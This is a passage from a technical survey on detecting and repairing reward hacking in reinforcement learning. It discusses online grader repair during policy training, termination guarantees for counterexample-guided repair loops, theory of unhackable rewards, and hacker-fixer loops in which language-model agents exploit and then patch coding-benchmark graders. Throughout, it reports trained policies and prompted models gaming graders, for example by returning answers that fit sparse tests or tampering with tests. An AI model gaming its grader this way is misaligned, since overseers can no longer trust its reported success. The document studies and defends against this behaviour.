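6. The patched grader takes effect at the next step. The system also tries the patch on similar repositories, where it has to pass the first and third gates.

The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attempts at the same task. Each attempt has an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Behaviour with a positive advantage becomes more likely. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts use an exploit, 2 solve the task and 10 fail, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing:

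| Attempt | Advantage before the patch | Advantage after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 1.29 | −0.38 |
| Honest solution | 1.29 | 2.65 |
| Failure | −0.77 | −0.38 |

The patch turns the exploit into an ordinary failure and doubles the advantage of an honest solution. If the group contains no honest solution, however, every reward and every advantage is 0 after the patch, so the group does not push the policy away from the exploit.

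The second and third gates also protect against false alarms. If the detector flags an honest solution, an accepted patch would have to make that solution fail while other honest solutions still pass. This is impossible if all correct solutions behave alike on the tests. In two of the runs with repair, correct solutions triggered 448 repair jobs, and the gates rejected every resulting patch. But correct solutions will not always behave alike, because a slow one can fail a time limit that a faster one meets. The third gate then protects only solutions similar to those it has stored.

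### What the timing changed

Lu and colleagues tested the final policies on 120 further tasks with open loopholes, allowing eight attempts at each. In the table, cumulative hacking is the average share of attempts during training that passed the grader without solving the task. Pass@8 is the share of held-out tasks with at least one genuine solution in eight attempts. Pass@8 was 24.2 percent before reinforcement learning.

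| Method | Cumulative hacking | Hacking on held-out tasks | Held-out Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Repair before training, task by task | 37.2% | 84.7% | 20.8% |
| Repair before training, spread to similar tasks | 0.05% | 0.3% | 41.7% |
| Repair during training, task by task | 0.30% | 0.2% | 44.2% |
| Repair during training, spread to similar tasks | 0.06% | 0% | 46.7% |

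The starting policy did not hack in any of its 960 attempts at the held-out tasks. After training without a defence, it hacked in 83 percent of attempts. A search limited to the starting policy had few hacks to find, and task-by-task repair before training fixed only 9 of the 256 training tasks.

But spreading the early fixes to similar tasks covered 192 of the 256 and reduced hacking to 0.05 percent, about the same as repair during training. Spreading the fixes before training was therefore enough to prevent hacking in this experiment. Repair during training did close the loopholes in the two families that the early repair missed entirely, which accounted for 14 of the 19 hacks remaining after early repair.

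Of the two methods that spread their fixes, one solved 56 tasks at Pass@8 and the other solved 50, with one training run each. A variant of online repair that waited 50 steps to apply each patch solved 47, even though its cumulative hacking was only 0.38 percent. Differences of this size may therefore have little to do with hacking.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) explain in *Wrong the Same Way* that a fix can help even on tasks it doesn't reach. Because all tasks share the same network weights, a task that accepts a wrong answer tends to make that answer more likely on other tasks, and a task that rejects it tends to make it less likely. Using a tiny network and 64 multiplication problems, they compared a patch for one wrong answer that every problem accepted with a patch for the same number of errors, each accepted by only one problem. True accuracy was higher with the first patch, by 8 points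 at one learning rate and 38 at another.

In a simplified version of their analysis, a wrong answer tends to spread while the share of tasks that accept it is above the policy's average pass rate. The same error can therefore become more common early in training and less common later, when the policy passes more often. This is a reason to repair loopholes shared by many tasks first.

Repairs also don't have to be instant. Without a defence, hacking began to rise sharply at step 72, so patches that arrived 20 or 50 steps late were still in time. If designers could predict this point, they would know how long a repair can wait. Deng and colleagues used data from ten runs of a smaller model to predict it for new training set-ups, with a typical error of 11 percent.

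The repairs themselves were cheap. With spreading, they took 0.49 GPU-hours, compared with at least 108 for a full training run.

### Penalising attempts or removing tasks

A detector can also trigger a penalty when it flags an exploit. This leaves the loophole open, so exploits the detector misses still earn the full reward, and training favours them over the ones it catches. Lu and colleagues tried this, using as the detector a language model that read the policy's reasoning and code. Cumulative hacking was 39.6 percent, slightly more than with no defence.

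Penalties based on the same execution evidence as the repairs reduced it to 0.14 percent, but Pass@8 reached only 38.3 percent. These penalties applied to more than ten times as many correct solutions as hacks, partly because some correct programs exceeded the detector's time limit.

Removing every flagged task did worst. Only 5 of the 256 tasks were left by step 55, and cumulative hacking rose to 44.6 percent. Even a low false-alarm rate removes many tasks, because a single false alarm is enough to remove one. If the detector flags 1.5 percent of correct solutions, a task with 16 correct solutions has more than a one-in-five chance of removal each time it comes up.

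Ignoring the flagged attempts but keeping their tasks worked much better, with 0.23 percent hacking and a Pass@8 of 40 percent. On hard tasks, though, exploits were often the only attempts that passed. Without them, 18.2 percent of groups had no differences in reward and so provided no training signal.

With online repair, a flag does not change the reward of the attempt that triggered it, so the policy gains no reward within that step by avoiding flags. This protection is weaker over many steps, because an exploit that never triggers a repair continues to earn reward.

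Lu and colleagues saw this on 32 further repositories whose tests covered only two or three examples. One task was to write a function of a whole number, and the examples were 3 and 7, both with the answer 1. The policy learned to return 1 for every number one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15. The usual detection programs mainly check for tampering, so they triggered only one repair in 60 steps, and hacking stayed at about 22 percent. Lu and colleagues then added a detector that runs the passing attempts on new inputs and compares their answers. This led to 88 additions to the tests, and hacking fell to 2.1 percent. The main limit had been detection rather than repair, since the repair model could fix 30 of the 32 repositories when asked directly.

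### Repair after the habit has formed

In another run, Lu and colleagues started online repair from a policy that already hacked in 88.3 percent of its training attempts. The rate fell to zero within two steps. Part of this drop comes from the definition of a hack, which includes only attempts that pass the grader. Once a patch blocks the exploit, the same attempt counts as a failure.

The policy had changed much less. After 80 steps with repair, it still hacked 85.7 percent of its attempts at held-out tasks, where the loopholes were open. Its Pass@8 was 25.8 percent, hardly better than before reinforcement learning. A policy that mostly hacks produces few legitimate solutions, so after a patch many groups probably had no successful attempt to learn from.

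When Beigi and colleagues restored a model's flawed reward, it resumed cheating within 22 steps, which is further evidence that such habits persist. If hacking is already common, it therefore seems safer to repair the reward and also return to an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did.

### How far the results extend

The policy was small, and it had seen thousands of examples of cheating before the experiment began. A larger model may find loopholes that neither the detectors nor the repair model can handle. Each task was a single round of editing. An agent that works for hours with databases and outside services has many more places to interfere with its grader, and evidence of that interference is harder to collect. Each method had only one run with one random seed, and Deng and colleagues found that identical settings can produce quite different results.

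Lu and colleagues also built the loophole families themselves, with a regular structure that made it easy to apply one fix to many tasks. In real projects, one patch may fit far fewer tasks. They tested the policies on 64 tasks with two kinds of loophole absent from training. The policies with online repair never hacked in 512 attempts, while the undefended policy hacked in 26 percent. This is encouraging, but Lu and colleagues designed both these loopholes and the detectors.

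Patches can also be too superficial. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), repeated patching ran for 100 rounds, and new loopholes appeared throughout. Many patches blocked the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism intact.

### A reward that changes during training

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the reward function stays the same. When a repair changes it during a run, the problem becomes *non-stationary*. At step t, training tries to increase

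Jₜ(π) = the expected return of policy π under the reward rₜ.

A repair replaces rₜ with a different function, so the best policy may change, and returns from before and after the repair are not comparable. On the race track at L = 30, the best possible return is 22.95 with the original reward, 9.80 after Repair 1 and 9.12 after Repair 2. A designer who watched only the return would see it fall with each repair, although the car goes from circling to driving the whole track. To track progress, the designer needs a measure that stays fixed across repairs, such as a hidden set of tests.

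Old data is another problem because some algorithms store past attempts or learn to predict future reward. After Repair 1, such a predictor would still predict a high return from circling until it had been trained on enough new attempts. GRPO largely avoids this because it compares only new attempts at the same task, as long as the same version of the grader scores the whole group. Jackson and colleagues likewise try to train each version of Composer on data from that version, which frequent releases make possible.

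A grader's accuracy can drift even without a repair, because the policy keeps producing new kinds of output. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robots, warns that this invalidates a grader's original calibration. Theory offers limited help so far. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), for example, analyses when hacking grows under a fixed, imperfect grader, so its results apply only between repairs.

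A successful run with online repair is also stronger evidence for its policy than for the final reward. The policy learned from a sequence of rewards, and its good behaviour may depend on that history. Lu and colleagues did not train a new policy from scratch on the final graders in any of their 20 runs. A designer who wants to reuse those graders still needs to test them this way, which again requires a complete run.

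## When the loop is guaranteed to stop

A designer can make any repair loop stop by searching less for counterexamples. With a budget of one simulation per round, the search soon finds none, and the loop returns whatever reward it has. A proof that the loop stops is therefore of little use without a proof that the final reward is correct, and even both together are of limited use if the loop needs a million rounds. Most known theorems establish only one or two of termination, correctness and a practical number of rounds, and most are about programs, neural networks or controllers rather than rewards.

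### Finite sets of candidates

If the designer considers only finitely many rewards, the loop must stop. Each counterexample rules out at least the current candidate, and the regression set keeps it ruled out. With n candidates, there can be at most n counterexamples. If the search is complete and the oracle is always right, the loop ends with a correct reward or with proof that no candidate is correct.

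The argument fails if the loop doesn't keep earlier counterexamples. Suppose the race-track designer remembers only the latest bad behaviour and checks only that it now returns less than driving the whole track. To stop the circling, the designer rewards each checkpoint only once. The search then finds the short cut at L = 30. The designer now rewards the finish only after both checkpoints, but again rewards every pass through a checkpoint. The short cut then returns 0, but circling returns 22.95 again, so the designer restores the previous reward, and the two rewards alternate forever. Repair 2, which combines both changes, would have ended the loop at any point. Boetius and Leue warn of the same kind of cycle when a safety critic forgets old unsafe runs.

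The number of rounds depends on how many candidates each counterexample rules out. Jha and Seshia show that the *teaching dimension*, a measure from learning theory, is a lower bound on the number of examples a loop needs if it has to identify a single correct candidate, whichever one that is. A teacher who knows the correct candidate could pick examples that rule out all the others. The fewest examples the teacher needs may depend on which candidate is correct, and the teaching dimension is the largest of these minimums.

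In the toy search for a straight line, for instance, only one of the 169 candidates, 7x, was correct. The inputs 7 and 4 together rule out the other 168, which no single input can do. The checker that counted downwards happened to return only these two inputs as counterexamples, while the one that counted upwards returned seven counterexamples.

Other sets of candidates require many more counterexamples. Suppose 100 rewards each fail in one configuration, a different one for each reward, and one further reward never fails. Each counterexample then rules out only one candidate, so identifying the correct reward from examples alone takes all 100. This is the worst possible case, since the teaching dimension is never more than the number of candidates minus one. A loop with a complete searcher could still stop at once if it happened to try the correct reward first, because the searcher would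 confirm it. A falsifier cannot confirm that a reward is correct, so a loop that uses one could not stop there.

Choosing the best counterexamples is also hard. Each configuration rules out some of the wrong candidates, and the designer wants the fewest configurations that together rule out all of them. This is the set cover problem, which Jha and Seshia use to prove that minimising the number of queries is NP-hard. Reward designers have an advantage because many different rewards usually lead to acceptable behaviour, and the loop has to find only one.

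### Infinite sets of candidates

A reward with even one adjustable weight has infinitely many versions, and ruling them out one at a time may never end. For infinite sets, Jha and Seshia therefore require only that the loop settle on a correct program after finitely many examples, not that it detect when it has done so. A designer whose loop met only this standard could have a correct reward and keep searching indefinitely.

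They compare four kinds of search, which differ in the counterexamples they return. The examples are ordered by a measure of size, such as the length of a track. They compare the searches by which problems a loop can solve with each, not by how quickly it solves them.

| Counterexamples returned | Loop that stores every example | Loop with limited memory |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Standard for comparison | Standard for comparison |
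| Always the smallest | Solves the same problems | Solves the same problems |
| Only those below a fixed size | Solves fewer | Solves fewer |
| Only those smaller than the largest good example so far | Solves fewer | Solves some new ones, fails on some others |

Asking for the smallest counterexample doesn't extend the guarantee to any more cases, because the loop can start from any counterexample and find the smallest by testing every smaller example in turn. For a reward, each test might take a training run, so searching for the smallest counterexample and searching for any counterexample can still take very different amounts of compute.

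A fixed size limit can cause the search to miss a faulty reward. On the race track, a one-time reward of 1.4 for each checkpoint works at all nine lengths up to 30 but fails at 33. A search limited to 30 steps finds no counterexample to this reward or to Repair 2, so no method of choosing candidates can use its results to distinguish them.

The search in the last row of the table works like an engineer who simulates a system only for as long as the longest known good run. If every failure is larger than every good example, this search never finds a failure. But the same restriction can help a loop with limited memory. The loop can propose candidates already known to be wrong and work out the size of the largest good example from whether each one returns a counterexample. It can then use that size to recover examples it has discarded. A loop that stores everything doesn't need to do this,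 which is another reason to keep the full regression set.

### Repair as robust optimisation

Boetius and colleagues study the repair of neural networks and other models as a problem in *robust optimisation*, where a solution has to satisfy a constraint for every possible input:

minimise J(θ) subject to g(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, X is the set of inputs, and g is negative when the model violates its specification on input x. J is the quantity to minimise, such as the distance from the original parameters. Reward repair has the same form if θ is the list of reward weights, x is a configuration, and g is the margin between good and bad behaviour, minus the required ε.

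In each round, the loop minimizes the objective over all θ that satisfy the constraint for the stored inputs. It then searches for the input with the lowest value of g and stops if this value is not negative. When it stops, θ is a correct repair with the lowest possible objective value. No solution to the full problem can have a lower value, because θ minimizes the same objective under fewer constraints. This proof requires a complete search and assumes that the loop can always solve the problem with fewer constraints, which may be difficult for a neural network.

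The loop always stops if g is linear in x and X is a polytope (a bounded region with flat sides, such as a box). A linear function has its lowest value at a corner of the polytope, so the worst counterexample is always one of finitely many corners. Once the search returns a corner that is already on the list, the current θ satisfies the constraint there and, since no other input is worse, everywhere else in X.

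This covers linear regression, for example. Boetius and colleagues prove a similar result for single neurons, whose output only rises or only falls as one input increases and the others stay fixed. But a box with ten parameters has 1,024 corners and one with 30 has over a billion, so the proof does not guarantee that the loop will stop soon.

When there are few corners, a designer can skip the loop and impose the constraint at every corner from the start. Boetius and colleagues did this for 100 small regression models that help a database find its entries. Afterwards, 72 of the models met the stricter of two error limits, compared with 58 and 30 for two existing repair loops. The direct method finds a repair whenever one exists, so the better of the two loops failed on 14 models that could have met the limit.

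The race track also has the same worst length, L = 30, under the original reward and both repairs, because the margin shrinks as the track gets longer. If the designer had stored the circling at L = 30 instead of L = 12, a car trained at that length under Repair 1 would have taken the short cut. Repair 1 would then have failed the retest, and the loop would have needed one counterexample instead of two. For most rewards, however, nobody knows in advance which configuration is worst.

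**Unbounded inputs.** If x can be any real number, the loop may never stop even though a solution exists. A simplified version of the example in Boetius and colleagues has a single parameter θ, with

g(θ, x) = max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) − 1 and J(θ) = max(0, −θ).

Setting θ = −1 satisfies the constraint for every x, but gives an objective value of 1. Any θ ≥ 0 gives 0, so the loop, which minimizes the objective, chooses from those values. Starting at θ = 0, the search can return x = 0, and the loop minimizes the objective while satisfying the constraint there by raising θ to at least 1. The search then returns x = 1, the loop raises θ to 2, and so on, with each repair moving θ further from the solution at −1.

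Something similar can happen on the race track if its length is unlimited. Suppose the designer rewards each checkpoint once, keeps the unconditional finish reward at 10, and raises the checkpoint reward in response to each short cut. For the whole track to return as much as the short cut, the reward per checkpoint has to be about 1.40 at 30 steps, 2.91 at 60, 6.10 at 120 and 18.6 at 300. No fixed reward is enough for every length, so longer tracks will always provide new counterexamples. This family of rewards contains no solution, and the designer has to use a reward outside it, as Repair 2 does.

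The termination proof for linear constraints requires the worst counterexample in each round. Boetius and colleagues show that if the loop accepts any counterexample, it can run forever on a simple problem. In their example, the parameter θ must be at least as large as every x between 0 and 1, and the goal is to keep θ as close to zero as possible, so the solution is θ = 1.

The loop starts at θ = 0. If the search returns the worst counterexample, x = 1, then θ moves to 1 and the loop stops. But suppose the search returns x = 1/6, which is also a valid counterexample. The loop moves θ to 1/6, the search returns 1/4, then 3/10, then 1/3, and in round N it returns

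x = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2).

In each round, θ moves just far enough to satisfy the new constraint. It reaches 0.490 after 100 rounds and never gets past 1/2. So a loop can make progress in every round and still not come close to a correct answer.

A tolerance solves this problem. If the search ignores violations smaller than 0.01, each counterexample raises θ by at least 0.01, and the loop stops after at most 100 rounds. The result may then be too small by up to 0.01.

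The same argument works whenever g changes by at most K per unit of distance between inputs, whatever θ is, and the search reports only violations of at least δ. The current θ satisfies the constraint at every stored input, so a new counterexample must be at least δ/K away from all of them. A bounded region has room for only finitely many points that far apart, so the loop must stop. The number of points can still be very large. A ten-dimensional unit cube has room for at least 26 billion points that are at least 0.1 apart. The argument doesn't apply if the margin jumps, as when an unlocked gate suddenly makes a short cut worthwhile, because then no finite K exists.

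Neural networks with bounded inputs are the most important case in practice. In 2023, Boetius and colleagues could neither prove that the loop always stops in this case without a tolerance nor find an example where it does not. The argument from corners does not apply because the worst input can lie anywhere inside the region and moves when the network changes. Their examples of endless repair rely on inputs that grow without limit, so those do not carry over either.

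In practice, accepting any counterexample usually worked. Boetius and colleagues compared searching for the first counterexample with searching for the worst one in 234 repair cases, using networks that recognise digits, help aircraft avoid collisions, predict particle collisions or index databases. With the two larger kinds of network, the worst counterexample more often led to a repair in fewer rounds, but finding it took so long that using the first one was usually faster overall. On the digit networks, starting with a falsifier made repair faster still. When the falsifier found nothing more, a complete searcher took over, and repair often took several more rounds, so a loop with only the falsifier would have stopped too early in those cases.

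### A bound for reward weights

The loop between 0 and 1 never stopped, partly because it always chose the smallest possible repair. Each new candidate was at the edge of the region that the stored counterexamples allowed, so the next counterexample could rule out almost nothing else. Choosing a candidate from the middle of that region avoids this problem.

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan use this idea in *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (2018) to prove that their loop stops. A control Lyapunov function assigns each state of a machine a value, similar to an energy, that a controller can always reduce until the machine reaches the desired state. Their loop searches for suitable coefficients for this function, and each counterexample gives linear inequalities that the coefficients must satisfy. The algorithm in *Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral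 Lyapunov functions from counterexamples* (2022) also chooses central candidates, a change made to ensure that it stops.

Reward weights allow the same argument. Suppose a reward has d weights, each between −R and R, so the possible weights fill a cube of volume (2R)ᵈ. For each configuration, the designer names one good behaviour that has to return at least ε more than any bad one. Each round then has three steps:

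1. Take as the candidate w the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits into the remaining region.
2. Find the optimal policy for w in each configuration, and ask the oracle whether any of these policies is bad.
3. If one is, remove all weights that violate w · (μ_good − μ_bad) ≥ ε, where μ_good and μ_bad are the feature totals of the good and the bad behaviour.

The bad policy is optimal for w, so it returns at least as much as the good behaviour. This means that w itself violates the inequality, and the cut removes the centre of the region together with everything on one side of it. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan cite a theorem that at most a fraction 1 − 1/d of the volume then remains. (This cannot be true for very small d. With a single weight, cutting an interval at its midpoint leaves half of it rather than nothing.)

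Now suppose that the acceptable weights include at least a small cube with sides of length 2δ. A correct cut never removes any of them, so after k cuts

(2δ)ᵈ ≤ (1 − 1/d)ᵏ (2R)ᵈ.

Taking logarithms gives

k ≤ d ln(R/δ) / (−ln(1 − 1/d)) ≤ d² ln(R/δ).

With five weights and R/δ = 100, the exact formula gives a bound of 103.2 and the simpler one gives 115. The loop therefore finds at most 103 counterexamples, and the next candidate has to pass. If each round takes a week of training, the loop could take two years.

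Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan also prove a bound that grows only in proportion to d. It follows the volume of the ellipsoid, which shrinks to at most 8/9 in each round, and it assumes that the acceptable weights include a ball of radius δ. The ellipsoid's volume is also much easier to calculate than that of the region. For R/δ = 100, the two bounds on the number of counterexamples are:

| Number of weights | Bound from the region | Bound from the ellipsoid |
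|---|---|---|
| 5 | 103 | 195 |
| 20 | 1,795 | 781 |
| 50 | 11,397 | 1,954 |

The ellipsoid gives the better bound only when there are more than nine weights.

These are worst cases, and a loop can finish much sooner. The delivery robot from the section on changing the reward had two penalties, a for each minute and b for each bump. Suppose both lie between 0 and 10, and the loop starts in the middle, at a = b = 5. In the packed lobby, a delivery then returns −35 and parking returns 0, so the loop removes all penalties with 8a + b > 9. This leaves a triangle with about 5 percent of the original area. Its centre, a = 0.375 and b = 3, satisfies all three of the robot's inequalities, so the loop stops after one counterexample.

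Because the candidate is central in the permitted region, the search can return any counterexample, not just the worst. However, the result is no longer the smallest possible change. This may be an advantage for rewards, since weights well inside the region also leave a wider margin in untested configurations.

The bound depends on several assumptions that real training only approximates:

- **Exact policy optimisation.** If training produces a bad policy that is not optimal, the good behaviour may already return enough under w. The inequality then holds at w, and the cut may remove nothing useful. If training misses the loophole, the loop may accept a faulty reward.
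- **A correct oracle.** A false alarm can cut away all the acceptable weights, and a missed loophole can end the loop too early.
- **Suitable features.** If no weights work with the given features, the region shrinks until the loop gives up. This does not show that the task has no good reward, only that these features and these named good behaviours leave no room for one, or less room than the loop assumes.
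- **A complete search.** Without it, the bound on the number of counterexamples still holds, but the final reward may be wrong.

In Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan's loop, a demonstrator, such as an existing controller, supplies a suitable action for each counterexample, and a separate checker examines every candidate. If the demonstrator is wrong, the loop may fail to find a solution, but any solution it finds is correct. A poorly chosen good behaviour has the same limited effect on reward repair. The oracle's mistakes are more serious because its verdicts determine both the cuts and the decision to stop.

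### Guarantees for Preference-Based Reward Repair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove two kinds of results about their method, which adds a learned correction to a written reward, but neither shows that the method stops.

The more ambitious result is that *regret*, the amount by which a policy's true return falls short of the best possible, adds up over T rounds to a total roughly proportional to √T. The average regret per round therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. This does not guarantee that the policy from any particular round is good.

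The proof applies to a variant that explores more and tracks all policies that could still be optimal, given the preferences so far. If comparing the current policy with the reference policy would not be informative enough, this variant compares the two remaining policies whose difference is most uncertain. The proof also assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of known features of a run. For complex rewards that are not linear in known features, tracking these policies and finding the most uncertain pair is intractable without further restrictions, so the experiments used the version without this exploration, and the regret bound does not apply to their results.

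The other result applies to the simpler version. If the optimal policy for the repaired reward is the same in two successive rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy under the true objective. In outline, the oracle has already compared the two policies, and the repaired reward is consistent with all the oracle's comparisons. If the oracle had preferred the reference policy, the repaired reward would also rank it higher, so the current policy would not be optimal for that reward.

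This proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum, that the oracle compares every possible pair of runs from the two policies, and that the correction fits every preference. It also assumes that the preferences are noise-free and depend on how far each run falls short of optimal decisions, rather than on its total return. In the experiments, the preferences were noisy and depended on total return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the assumption about preferences strong for their experiments.

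Even with all these assumptions, the theorem guarantees only a policy no worse than the reference policy. If the reference were randomly initialised, for example, the result would be guaranteed only to be no worse than random. The policy could also keep changing forever, in which case the theorem would guarantee nothing.

### Unhackable rewards

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also show that, once the policy stops changing, the repaired reward and the true one are unhackable with respect to two policies, the current one and the reference. Ideally, this would be true of every policy, so that no amount of training on the repaired reward could make the true return worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove that this is almost never possible. (This is the paper that the opening section cited under its other title, with "Gaming" in place of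 "Hacking".)

Two rewards are unhackable on a set of policies if switching between policies in the set never raises the expected return under one reward while lowering it under the other. They are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order, and a reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same return. Two non-trivial rewards are unhackable on the set of all policies, including stochastic ones, only if they are equivalent. The shorter version of the theorem in the opening section, which requires one reward to be constant, leaves out the case of equivalent rewards. This omission matters little in practice, since a designer who could write an equivalent reward would not need repairs.

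An expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If the policy acts at random, these frequencies can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Unless the same changes raise the expected returns under the two rewards, some small change raises one return and lowers the other.

Skalse and colleagues give an example of a proxy that is unhackable when policies are deterministic but hackable when they can be random. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either always or never cleans each room, the proxy is unhackable, because cleaning one more rewarded room gains the owner at least as much as neglecting the kitchen can lose. If the robot can choose at random, one policy might clean the attic half the time and nothing else, while another always cleans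 the kitchen and cleans the attic 40 percent of the time. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, by 0.5 to 0.4, but the second is worth more to the owner, by 1.4 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same result holds even if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy.

But the repair loop requires only that nearly optimal policies meet the objective, not that the reward rank every pair of policies correctly. Repair 2 on the race track is hackable in the strict sense. At L = 12, a car that always collects both checkpoints but never finishes gets a return of 1.88, while one that drives the whole track to the finish in a tenth of its runs and otherwise stalls gets only 1.07. A well-trained car will do neither, because failing to finish lowers the return by at least 7.40 at every length. A policy within 0.1 of the best return can therefore fail in at most about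 1.4 percent of its runs.

Skalse and colleagues also show that unhackable rewards can exist on restricted sets of policies. Every finite set allows a non-trivial unhackable pair that is not equivalent, provided its policies differ in how often they take some action. Some infinite sets also allow such a pair. Policies that never act at random form a finite set if there are finitely many states and actions. A particular proxy may still be hackable on such a set. For example, a proxy might give a reward of 1 for each room cleaned. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, the pair is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy gives more reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen alone, but the owner would prefer the clean kitchen.

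The robot has only eight possible cleaning plans, so a designer can check all 28 pairs by hand. Most tasks have far too many policies for this, so a designer can compare only the few that training or a search produces.

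## How often repaired rewards fail on fresh counterexamples

For most tasks, nobody can prove that a repaired reward is sound, so the designer has to test how often it fails when attacked again. A *fresh counterexample* is a loophole that a new search finds in the repaired reward and that was not used in the repair. The designer freezes the reward, runs the new search and counts the failures.

The regression set can't show how often a repaired reward fails on fresh counterexamples, because the loop accepts a repair only when every stored case passes. Any accepted reward therefore scores 100 percent on that set, whether it is good or bad. On the race track, Repair 1 passed the only stored case but still failed at three of the nine lengths.

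A new search can use new configurations, a different or stronger search method, newly trained policies or longer training. Each of these can reveal failures that the others miss. The repaired insulin reward, for example, failed only when training ran longer than usual.

The new searcher should have no information from the repair loop, and it should also attack the original reward for comparison. The designer has to measure how often legitimate work still earns the reward, since a grader that rejects everything has an attack success rate of zero.

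Researchers count attack success either per attempt or per task, where a task counts as exploited if at least one attempt succeeds. The rates below are per attempt unless otherwise noted.

### The first hacker-fixer loop

The fullest evidence concerns the programs that grade coding agents. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, first asked how common loopholes are. They told three leading models to cheat on 1,968 tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal. Without seeing the graders' code, the models found exploits in 323 of them, or 16 percent. (The follow-up paper counts 409 of 1,860 tasks from the same number of recorded hacks, so the share is approximate.)

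The repair loop uses three language-model agents. A *hacker*, which can read the grader's code, gets up to three attempts to earn the reward without doing the task. A *fixer* then changes the grader to block the exploit, and a *solver* attempts the task honestly. The change is kept only if the solver passes. The loop runs for up to ten rounds and stops early if the hacker fails. Fixers working on different tasks can share patches.

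Gemini 3 Flash acted as both hacker and fixer. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the repaired rewards, sometimes with a description of a publicly known exploit. The two benchmarks were KernelBench, where the task is to write GPU programs that run faster than a reference program, and Terminal Bench, which contains varied terminal tasks.

| Benchmark | Measure | Before repair | After repair |
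|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (1 task) | Attacks without hints | 76% | 0% |
| | Attacks with a known exploit | 62% | 0% |
| | Honest solutions accepted | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench (77 tasks) | Attacks without hints | 39% | 17% |
| | Attacks with a known exploit | 50% | 39% |
| | Honest solutions accepted | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench zeros come from a single task, though all the tasks share the same grading code. Zhong and colleagues also collected the attacks once and scored the same submissions against every version of the grader, so no attacker could respond to the new defences. That is reasonable for attackers who never see the grader or get feedback from it.

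Reaching 98 percent for honest solutions also required an extra repair. To save time, the KernelBench loop used a fixed reference solution instead of a solver. The reference did not use a standard method of loading custom code, so the loop did not detect that the fixer had blocked that method. The final grader rejected every honest solution from both test models until another call to the fixer relaxed two restrictions. Applying the same relaxation to the grader from round 5 raised the success rate of attacks without hints from 0 to 61 percent, so the excessive restrictions had presumably blocked most of these attacks at that stage.

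On Terminal Bench, known exploits succeeded more often after repair in one variant of the loop, where the hacker could not read the grader's code. Their success rate rose from 42.9 percent of attempts to 50.7 percent, after a judge had removed honest solutions from the count. Zhong and colleagues think the hacker never tried this kind of exploit, so the fixer left it open while adding new code that such exploits could use.

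### Isolating the grader and protecting honest solutions

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, by Zeng and many of the same researchers, extends the method. Many exploits work because the agent and the grader share a workspace, where the agent can alter the tests or the tools that run them. The new method therefore first moves the grader into a separate container, which receives only listed files from the agent's workspace.

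To draw up this list, the system runs a reference solution and records which files change. The first version is deliberately generous, so that it does not exclude honest work. It may still let through altered tests or tools, and later repairs can shorten it. Each round then has three steps:

1. **Attack.** The hacker reads the current grader and file list and gets three attempts. A judge discards any attempt that did the task honestly.
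2. **Repair.** The fixer changes the grader, the agent's environment or the file list.
3. **Check.** A change has to pass three checks. A reviewing model rejects it if it weakens a meaningful test or alters the task. Every stored honest solution must still pass. Finally, a new solver that sees only the original instructions must complete the task.

If a change fails a check, the fixer receives the reason and can retry up to three times. The loop runs for at most 15 rounds and can stop early when the hacker finds nothing.

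The new solver catches mistakes that stored solutions miss. In an image classification task, one repair passed the checks on all 11 stored solutions. The solver then wrote an honest program that needed a file missing from the list, so the system rejected the repair. The fixer restored the file and kept the new defences.

### Fifteen rounds on Terminal Bench

GPT-5.6-Luna, one of OpenAI's weaker models, hacked and fixed the graders for 102 Terminal Bench tasks. Zeng and colleagues chose tasks that Luna could both solve and exploit, so the rates do not describe the benchmark as a whole. They froze the graders at several stages and had Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 5 attack each version, with three attempts per task and no knowledge of the earlier hacks and fixes. An attack counted only if it earned full reward and another model judged it to be a hack.

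| Version of the graders | No hints | Known exploits described | Grader's code visible | Honest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Isolated, no repairs yet | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

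Isolation accounted for most of the progress against attackers who could not see the code. It had little effect on attackers who could see it, and nearly all the progress against them came from the repairs.

The returns diminish quickly. With the code visible, the first two rounds lowered the success rate by 9.7 percentage points per round. The gain was then 1.3 points per round up to round 5, 1.2 up to round 10 and 0.8 up to round 15. At that last pace, reaching zero would take about 80 more rounds. Without hints, progress had almost stopped by round 5. One likely reason is that the loop can end for a task once Luna fails three times, which leaves open whatever Luna cannot find. (The last gain amounts to 12 of 306 attempts and could partly be noise.)

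By the end, Opus 5 could still exploit 71.6 percent of the tasks at least once when it could read the code. Its average success rate across all attempts was 63.1 percent, which suggests that it succeeded in about 88 percent of its attempts on those tasks. The average therefore combines some graders that withstood every attempt with a larger number that usually failed.

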